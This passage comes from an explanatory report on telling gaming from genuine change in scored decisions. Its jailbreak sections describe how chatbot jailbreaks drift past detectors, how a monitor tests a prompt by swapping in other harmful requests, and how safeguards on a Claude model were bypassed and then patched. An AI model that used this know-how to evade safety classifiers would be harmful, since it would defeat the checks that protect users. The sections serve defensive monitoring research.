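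To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Retraining on the most uncertain half gave a miss rate of 2.2% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly worse than never retraining. The detector would learn the most from these prompts if they were labeled correctly, but it is also most likely to label them wrongly.

### Testing what a prompt does

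Self-training cannot be relied on to catch a completely new kind of jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that ignores how a prompt is worded. It works as follows:

1. An automatic moderation tool checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. Most ordinary prompts go no further.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The monitor replaces that request with each of ten known harmful requests in turn and sends the results to a small test model. The ten requests involve different kinds of harm, and the test model normally refuses them all.
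4. The monitor counts the kinds of harm in the answers. If there are at least five, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

The monitor counts kinds of harm because some prompts keep producing answers to their original request even after another request replaces it. All ten answers then contain the same kind of harm, so the count is only one.

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer. The paper's introduction mistakenly calls this figure the true positive rate. The monitor missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, partly because some had failed or had asked for something fairly harmless. The self-trained detector missed only 0.2% of these prompts.

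The results reversed for unfamiliar attacks. The researchers created jailbreaks with two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from their dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the monitor caught 51% of those from AutoDAN and 79% from GCG, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

The principle is to test what an input does, since its wording will change. However people reword a jailbreak, it is useful to them only if it makes a model comply with harmful requests. Piet and colleagues report that the monitor's performance stayed constant over the ten months without retraining. Their method also has an advantage over the equal-score test for borrowed credit histories, which requires a lender to make loans and wait for defaults. A chatbot company can immediately try a suspicious prompt on a test model, with as many requests as it likes.

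The test also has weaknesses. It runs only after the chatbot has answered, so it can't prevent the first successful use of a jailbreak. It misses jailbreaks written for a specific request, since these fail when the monitor substitutes another. The moderation tool sometimes flags harmless answers to prompts that contain words such as "wound" or "abuse". A test model sometimes answers harmful requests without any jailbreak, which can make a plain harmful question look like a jailbreak.

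Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor mainly to alert human analysts to possible new threats, which the analysts could then add to the detector's training data. They also tested letting the monitor automatically reclassify prompts the detector had passed. The detector already caught 99.8% of the jailbreaks in this dataset, so there was little room to improve. The share caught rose to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%.

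Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also looks at more than the prompt. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a check that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards plan also lists more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline. Reading an answer shows whether a jailbreak worked for one request, and a tester can substitute other requests to see whether it would work for someone else.

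### What made the prompts change

The rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% does not show that people were gaming the detector. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either do not know about it or do not adapt to it. That fits their data, because they trained the detector on old prompts and nobody in 2023 could have been responding to it.

As developers trained their chatbots to refuse known jailbreaks, users looked for new ones and shared those that worked. These users were gaming the chatbots, since rewording a harmful request does not make it less harmful, but they were not adapting to the detector. Tests on a fixed set of attacks generally overstate how robust a detector will be against attackers who adapt to it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds this problem in detectors that inspect a model's internal states.

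The speed of the drift is also uncertain because the researchers partly simulated it. They drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from just 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They sampled ten for each day by simulating users, half of whom chose texts in proportion to total votes and half in proportion to how quickly the texts were gaining votes.

Each text therefore appears about 39 times on average, with a different harmful request inserted each time. A detector that learns a text once will probably recognize its later copies. Total votes build up gradually, which keeps older popular texts in the sample for months. The slow drift that makes self-training work therefore comes partly from how the researchers built the dataset. About 900 other jailbreaks, mainly from forums and prompt-sharing sites, kept their real dates and are better evidence of timing. However,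 the main results combine both groups.

None of the 76 texts changes its wording during the period, but new texts appear and existing ones become more or less popular, so some of the shift is a change in the mix of attacks. Because the harmful requests came from fixed lists, the study cannot show whether people began to ask for different things.

The benign prompts also changed as people found new uses for chatbots. This matters because a company has to decide in advance how suspicious a prompt must look before the detector flags it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one set of benign prompts may produce a very different false positive rate on another, and that the curated prompts often used to set thresholds can differ greatly from real conversations. Piet and colleagues' benign prompts came from real users, which is a strength of their study. But there were fewer than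 20,000, so a 0.1% false positive rate means at most about 20 flagged prompts.

A company could watch for drift by monitoring the detector's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The alarm caught 86.8% of the shifts he created. However, he created most of them by adding harmful prompts to benign ones, and the alarm responds to a change in that mix as well as to new wording. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless he recalibrated the alarm on similar traffic.

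Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer a way to distinguish new attacks from a changed mix of old ones. They define a source as an attack method used on a particular model. They use the model's internal response to each incoming attack to measure how unusual that attack would be for each known source. If a source has 99 saved prompts and only one is at least as unusual as the new prompt, the new prompt gets a p-value of (1 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.02. They convert this to an evidence score of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A prompt that came from the source would score about 1 on average.

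The monitor averages this evidence over the latest ten prompts for each known source, and the source with the lowest average fits best. If the average is 1 for source A and 3.9 for source B, the attacks look like A's and there is nothing new to report. If the averages are 3.5 and 3.9, neither source fits well. The monitor raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. A switch from A to B may cause a false alarm while the latest ten prompts include some from each, but after 12 prompts from B the earlier ones no longer affect the result.

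This monitor detected 46% of unseen sources, and a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 65%. The method assumes that someone has already separated attacks from ordinary prompts, and that an attacker stays with one source long enough for the evidence to build up.

### How quickly companies update their detectors

The 2023 prompts come from an early period when many people copied ready-made jailbreaks from public websites such as JailbreakChat, which has since closed. More recent evidence about real traffic comes mostly from companies that sell the systems they describe. This evidence is clearer about how often the companies revise their safeguards than about how quickly attacks change.

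Staff at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, used to update its detector by hand. Finding a new threat, labeling fresh examples and retraining the model took from a few days to about two weeks, and they could handle three or four new threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a largely automated system now updates the detector in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In the two months after its introduction in April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

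Those 15 threats do not measure how quickly jailbreaks change, because some are subjects the detector had never learned to block, such as help with gambling, which people may ask about in ordinary language. Still, updating the detector within a day would considerably change the contest between it and its attackers, since in the theory of retraining as a game, the side that adapts more slowly leads.

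Sangfor's system looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff, not the detector, judge whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. For a new jailbreak style, the system then generates both harmful and harmless prompts in that style, so that the detector does not learn to treat the style as dangerous. This avoids the mistake platforms make when they block a code word and remove health education along with the posts they meant to stop.

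On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by 30 June the company had a new classifier that blocked that method in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers one method that the developers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

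*Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards against misuse for hacking with every launch since February 2026. The company also retests each system against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which is sensible because an update that stops a new attack could make an old one work again. It has a 24-hour program for responding to new findings.

Some evidence suggests that jailbreaking is not a constantly escalating contest. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than two million conversations and found that jailbreaks were generally no more complex than ordinary prompts. In the WildChat data, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time. The chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute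 to an update of the underlying model.

This does not contradict Piet and colleagues, because people can change the wording of a jailbreak without making it more complex. The study defines a jailbreak as a conversation in which both the user's message and the answer are toxic, so it would miss a politely worded jailbreak and count a rude exchange in which the user never tried to get around a refusal. Still, frequent updates by developers do not prove that attackers are becoming more sophisticated.

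Updating a classifier can also create shifts in a company's own records. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology and sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Someone who tracked only diverted requests would see a steep fall and might conclude that people had stopped asking about dangerous biology. To avoid this mistake, a company could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of prompts and use the difference to adjust its baseline.

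## How to tell gaming from genuine change

No single test would have worked in all six cases, because the investigators had different data and were looking for different kinds of gaming.

| Case | Feature gamed | Who gamed it | What they knew | Test that exposed it | Data it needed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's poverty index | Answers about housing, schooling and possessions | Mainly local officials, it seems | The formula and the cutoff | A break in the scores at 47 that household surveys lacked | Every family's score, and surveys where nobody gained by lying | Who changed a given answer |
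| US credit scores | Length and quality of credit history | Relatives, and strangers for a fee | That an old account raises a score | More defaults than among others with the same score | Years of repayment records | How far differences between families explain the gap |
| Phone-based scores in Kenya | Calls and texts | Paid volunteers | The formula, in some weeks | Random rewards for single behaviors | A paid experiment | What people would do for a larger loan |
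| Medicare payments | Diagnoses on record | Insurers and doctors | What each diagnosis pays | Higher scores for the same people under private plans | Risk scores for everyone on Medicare in a county | Whether an extra diagnosis was false |
| Banned words online | Wording of posts | Users | Often only rumors | Respellings that multiplied after Instagram restricted the originals | Posts from before and after | Whether a writer was evading a rule or following a fashion |
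| Jailbreaks | Wording of prompts | Chatbot users | Which published prompts had worked | Other harmful requests placed in the same prompt | A test model and ten known requests | Whether anyone was reacting to the detector |

Most of these tests needed data that a decision rule does not produce in normal use. A lender that stores only its own inputs and decisions could do little more than look for a break at its cutoff.

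Which test is useful depends on how much people know about the rule. A monitor should expect a sharp pattern, like the one at Colombia's cutoff, only if people could have learned the rule. If they are guessing, as many video creators were, the monitor should look for a looser shift in whatever direction they believe will help them.

### What each cause predicts

A test can separate two causes only if they would produce different results.

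| Test | Gaming | Improvement | Outside shock | Composition change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count cases on each side of the cutoff | An excess on the favorable side, if people can aim for it | The same excess, if people stop once they qualify | The distribution moves but stays smooth | Usually smooth, with a gap if people who expect to fall short stay away |
| Compare with a source where nobody gains by lying | Only the official records move | Both move | Both move | Both move if they cover the same mix of people, otherwise perhaps only the official records |
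| Compare outcomes at the same score | People who gained points do worse than others | They do equally well | Everyone's outcomes change together | Newcomers do equally well, unless they differ in ways the score misses |
| Compare movements with measured costs | Features that pay well and are cheap to change move most | The same, if real changes are cheap too | Movements have little to do with weights or costs | Features that carry no weight move too |
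| Compare what different organizations report for the same people | Differences remain | Differences remain if an organization really changes the people it serves | All reports move together | Differences disappear |
| Check whether the change follows the rule in time and place | It starts after the rule, and only where the rule applies | The same timing, but the banned content itself declines | It also appears where there is no rule | New users bring it, and existing users do not change |
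| Try the altered input | A reworded jailbreak still draws harmful answers | It no longer does | Prompts on new topics mostly draw harmless answers | Each kind of prompt works as before, in different proportions |

Honest effort can produce the same break at the cutoff as hiding a refrigerator. If a lender treats everyone above 600 alike, an applicant at 590 who pays off real debt has no reason to go far past 600. In Colombia, the smooth survey scores ruled out honest effort as the cause. A lender would have to check whether people just above the cutoff default more often than their scores imply.

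A comparison source can also mislead when the mix of applicants changes. If a rival closes and its careful borrowers come to this lender, the lender's records will improve while a national survey stays the same, which is the same pattern that lying would produce. Following the same people in both sources avoids this problem.

A quicker check for composition change is to look at features the rule ignores. Someone who hides card debt has no reason to change her address, whereas a new group of applicants may well live somewhere else. The check can fail if people misjudge the rule, like the applicants who stressed their analytical side for an AI.

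### Dividing up a default rate

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes cases where a model changes only the features from cases where it also changes how the features relate to outcomes. Gaming is the second kind, so repayment is useful evidence for telling it from genuine change.

Suppose that before a website published the lender's factors, 100 borrowers had scores from 600 to 619, and 8% of them defaulted. Among borrowers with scores from 580 to 599, 14% defaulted. After publication, 200 borrowers have scores from 600 to 619, and 11% of them default.

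The band now has 22 defaults. If the original 100 members still default at 8%, they account for eight, and the 100 newcomers account for the other 14. The newcomers therefore default at 14%, the same rate as their old band, so their records changed without their becoming more reliable. If they had become as reliable as their new scores indicated, the band would have had only 16 defaults.

This arithmetic works for groups but can't show which individuals gamed the rule. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) defines the difference for a person whom the lender would have been right to refuse. She has improved if approving her is now correct, and has gamed the rule if approving her is a mistake. But 86 of the 100 newcomers repay, and most of those 86 would have repaid with their old records too, so repayment doesn't show that a particular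 borrower improved, because nobody can observe what she would have done with her old record.

A recession could also produce an 11% default rate. Suppose the newcomers are as reliable as the original 100, because they paid off debt or came from a rival with careful customers. A recession then multiplies everyone's default rate by 1.375. The default rate across all 200 borrowers is then 11%, which again makes 22 defaults.

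| Borrowers | Default rate before | After, if the newcomers gamed the score | After, if there was a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 at 600–619 | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| Newcomers at 600–619 | 14%, in the band below | 14% | 11% |
| Everyone at 600–619 | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| Borrowers at 700–719 | 2% | 2% | 2.75% |
| Loans made without using the score | 10% | 10% | 13.75% |

The last two rows separate the explanations. People at 700 had nothing to gain from this lender by changing their records, since it would have approved them anyway. If they default more often than before, the economy is a likelier cause than gaming. But other lenders use the same scores and may have higher cutoffs, so some people at 700 could have gamed their scores to qualify with one of them. A recession may also hit people near 600 much harder than people at 700. The lender should check how closely the two groups'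 default rates moved together in earlier downturns.

A portfolio of loans made without using the score avoids some of these problems. The lender might, for example, make small loans to anyone with two years in the same job. Inflating a score doesn't affect who gets one of these loans, so their default rate still reflects the economy. The best comparison is with borrowers in that portfolio who resemble the original 100. The portfolio can mislead if its mix of borrowers changes, for instance because people the lender refuses elsewhere start applying there.

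These comparisons are necessary because the lender's own records may not be enough. Barboza and colleagues point out that a change in an unrecorded cause can alter the relation between recorded features and outcomes even though the features' own effects stay the same. Job security could be such a cause. Observational data alone cannot show that the features' effects have stayed the same.

Both explanations may be partly right. Suppose default rates in the comparison groups rise by one eighth. The original 100 should then default at 9%, so the newcomers account for the other 13 of the 22 defaults. If the newcomers had not changed, 15.75% of them would have defaulted. Their rate of 13% is about 41% of the way from 15.75% to 9%, so roughly two-fifths of the rise in their scores reflected genuine change and the rest was gaming.

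These figures look more exact than they are. With 100 borrowers before and 200 after, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about four times in ten. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for how many cases each group needs before a difference between two rates, a and b, becomes statistically significant at the 5% level:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

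They derived it for experiments with random predictions, but the arithmetic applies to any two default rates. A lender needs about 209 borrowers per group to tell 8% from 14%, and about 734 to tell 8% from 11%. With groups of these sizes, the difference would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and the lender would need roughly twice as many borrowers to detect it four times out of five.

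### When outcomes come late or never

A lender may have to wait a year or more to see which borrowers default, but it usually wants to react to a shift sooner. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to estimate a model's performance without recent outcomes. *Importance weighting* uses old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble the new cases. It assumes that people with a given record still behave as such people did in the past. *Optimal transport* pairs each new case with an old one and reuses the old outcome. It assumes that people's records changed but the people themselves did not.

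The researchers tried both methods on data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. They measured the error in each method's estimate of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. When they simulated a real fall in users' activity, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average and optimal transport by 0.41. When they simulated a database fault that set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. When both happened, each method did worse than assuming that the model's performance had not changed.

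Leest and colleagues study faulty data systems rather than gaming, but a borrowed credit history resembles the database fault they describe because both change the record without changing the person. Under the first assumption, the lender would expect 16 defaults in the upper band, and under the second, 22. It can treat these figures as a range until it sees the real outcomes. In their theory, Shrivastava and colleagues make the first assumption, that the old relation between features and outcomes still holds after people respond.

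Leest and colleagues get better estimates by monitoring the data system itself, which can show that a table failed to load. A lender has no similar log to show that an applicant borrowed from her brother, but it could check her credit file again three months after making the loan. If her card utilization has gone from 20% back up to 60%, she may well have temporarily hidden the debt for the application, though losing her job could have the same effect.

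The whole attribution rests on the 14% default rate in the lower band, which a lender with a cutoff of 600 can't observe from its current loans because it makes none there. It could use its own records from when its cutoff was lower. It could also use other lenders' records, but people whom another lender approved at 590 presumably had something else in their favor.

The cleanest method is to approve a random sample of applicants below the cutoff. If 14% of them default, a sample of 210 loans would produce about 13 more defaults than 210 loans at the 8% rate. At $5,000 per default, it would cost the lender roughly $63,000 to learn their default rate.

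Even a good estimate for the lower band can mislead, because the people who leave the band may not be typical of it. An applicant whose brother can lend her money may be a safer borrower than others in the band. If the people who moved up would have defaulted at a rate of 11% anyway, the lender would wrongly conclude that they had improved.

### Arbitrary decisions as a test

An organization can also use an experiment to find out whether people react to its model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, by Gower-Winter, Krempl and three colleagues, describes a test called CheckerBoard. It replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and checks whether the inputs follow. It has three stages:

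1. Divide the range of one feature into strips and give neighboring strips opposite predictions, whatever the true answers. A lender might approve everyone with card utilization below 50% and refuse everyone else. After a set number of cases, called the *trial length*, swap the predictions, and keep swapping them.
2. In each trial, compare the first few cases with the last few. For each type of case, such as people who repay, record how much more or less common it became where the pattern's prediction was correct and where it was wrong.
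3. Use a statistical test to see whether these two sets of changes differ. If they do, conclude that predictions are moving the inputs.

The swaps help rule out other causes. A recession might gradually fill one strip, but its effect is unlikely to reverse each time the lender swaps the predictions.

The researchers simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually with a trial length of 1,000. The test detected more in longer trials because reactions had more time to build up, and it was unlikely to detect weak reactions in short trials. But a long trial is also more likely to include an outside shift, and detection fell sharply when sudden outside shifts came more often than swaps.

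Few organizations would let CheckerBoard make all their decisions. It still worked with about a quarter of the cases when a model that guessed at random handled the rest. It did much worse alongside a model with a simple cutoff. Giving that model a quarter of the cases cut the detection rate from 100% to 58%, and giving it half cut the rate to 4%. People soon adjusted to the cutoff and stopped changing, which left little to detect. CheckerBoard is therefore better suited to a new model than to one that people have had years to learn.

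In runs with no reaction to find, the test still reported one 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the settings. The researchers call this low, but their significance level of 0.01 implies a rate of about 1%. If one model in five really causes its inputs to change and the test always detects it, then with a false detection rate of 20%, only 20 of every 36 detections would be correct.

The researchers tried the test only on synthetic data and on real datasets to which they had added simulated reactions. Detection was nearly perfect on datasets about loans and water quality, except when reactions were very weak. The test detected nothing in a dataset of credit card transactions, of which only 0.17% were fraudulent.

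A correct detection shows only that predictions affect the inputs. In the main simulations, no individual changes. When the pattern's prediction matches a case's true type, similar cases become more likely to arrive, so the mix of cases changes. The test would respond in much the same way to gaming or to improvement.

The method also requires deliberately arbitrary decisions, so a lender would refuse sound borrowers and approve unsound ones for months. The second stage depends on true outcomes, which the lender would have to wait for and would never get for the people it refused. With 1,000 applicants a month, it would need more than eight years to collect 100,000 cases. Applicants would also have to notice each swap and react before the next one, whereas the simulated population reacts immediately.

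In their later paper, Gower-Winter and Krempl use random predictions for a different purpose, to test whether a prediction changes the outcome itself, as when a high interest rate causes a default. Their one test on real data used the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but showed no sign of an effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 views detected it only about half the time.

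### When an outside event makes gaming cheap

An outside event can cause a shift by making a rule easier to game. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that real shifts rarely come from the model alone, and combines people's reaction to the model with an outside shift, weighted by their relative strength. This works well when gaming happens to coincide with a recession, but less well when an outside event makes gaming easier, because the event then acts through people's reaction to the rule.

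In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied such a case on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs with a bid and a brief cover letter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the site added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Human employers made the hiring decisions, but a model that scored cover letters would have had the same problem.

The researchers used a language model to grade how well each letter fitted the job posting, on a scale from 0 to 18. The average was 5.16 before ChatGPT and 7.50 from late March 2024 onward. Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.88.

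A change in who applied cannot be the main cause of the rise, although the share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the site grew from 12.5% to 20.7%. Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's letters over time and found that scores were stable until a sharp rise in April 2023. Employers may have contributed a little, because the average job posting grew from 93 to 130 words, which gave applicants more details to mention.

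The workers do not seem to have improved along with their letters. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on a hired worker's letter was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the estimate was almost zero, and its margin of error rules out an effect much larger than half a percentage point. The time a worker had spent on the application still predicted success about as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the letters which workers had taken more care.

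Galdin and Silbert could see outcomes only for people who were hired. A worker hired despite a weak letter probably had some other strength, which would hide part of the letter's value. This bias was presumably larger while employers still relied on letters, so it probably makes the change look smaller than it was.

Under the causal definition, tailoring a letter was gaming even before ChatGPT, because two minutes of writing does not make anyone a better programmer. Galdin and Silbert argue that tailoring was informative because it took effort, and more able workers were more willing to make it. A feature can therefore remain useful for years while people game it, then stop being useful when gaming it takes less effort.

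Checking only for changes in the decision rule would miss this, because the rule did not change when the tool appeared. A better warning sign is a feature whose average rises while its relation to outcomes weakens. A lender could watch for this by tracking how well each feature predicts default among its most recent borrowers with known outcomes.

### Choosing a response

| What the evidence suggests | Retrain? | Drop or reduce the feature? | Audit? | Reset the baseline? |
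|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming with false records | Only after correcting them | If audits cost too much | Yes | No |
| Gaming with accurate records | Only in a way that allows for gaming | Yes | Little use | No |
| Improvement | Usually unnecessary | No | No | Yes, once outcomes confirm it |
| Temporary shock, such as a recession | Adjust the predicted rates for now | No | No | No, but note the dates |
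| Lasting outside change | Yes | Only if it no longer predicts | No | Yes |
| New reporting rule | Yes, after converting old records | No | Check the data source | Yes |
| Composition change | Only if newcomers' outcomes differ at the same score | No | No | Adjust it to the new mix |

The size of a shift is a poor guide to how urgently the lender should respond. Leest and colleagues point out that a fault that wipes out a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while slightly outdated values in another feature may seriously degrade its performance. Before changing anything, the lender should estimate how many more mistakes it will make if it does nothing.

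Retraining can be slow: if a lender waits a year after each round to see who defaults, the roughly four rounds that helped in the Kenyan simulations would take about four years. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* proposes methods that compare models before deployment, possibly with a single dataset, whereas retraining needs a sequence of datasets.

Dropping a feature removes the reason to game it, but also loses any information it still provides about honest people. Galdin and Silbert simulated their market as it would be if employers could learn nothing from cover letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. In the real market, employers gave letters less weight after ChatGPT but did not ignore them. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant as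 much as bidding about $26 less; afterward, the equivalent was about $15 less.

An audit can find only false records. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) distinguishes these from real changes to a feature, whether or not the change affects the outcome. A borrowed credit history would pass an audit because the applicant's record really did change, even if the applicant is no more likely to repay.

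The attribution also limits what an audit is worth. Suppose the lender's interest rate just covers an 8% default rate. The 100 newcomers, who default at 14%, cause six more defaults than the interest rate covers. At $5,000 each, these cost the lender $30,000. Since the lender does not know who the newcomers are, it has to check all 200 borrowers in the band. Even a perfect audit would lose money if it cost more than $150 per person.

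The choice of baseline affects whether the lender notices the next shift. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows that what a drift alarm detects depends on which cases it compares. Suppose the lender's average score rises steadily from 640 to 655 over a year. Comparing the first half of the year with the second gives averages of about 644 and 651, a difference of only half the real change. Comparing each month with the previous one gives a rise of just over one point, which may never trigger an alarm. The lender should therefore keep its original baseline even after it adopts a new one.

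The lender can also reset its baseline in part. If outcomes suggest that 40% of the 15-point rise in the average score was real improvement, it can move the baseline from 640 to 646 and keep treating the other nine points as gaming. It should record the reason for the change, because a recession may reverse improvement that came from a strong economy.
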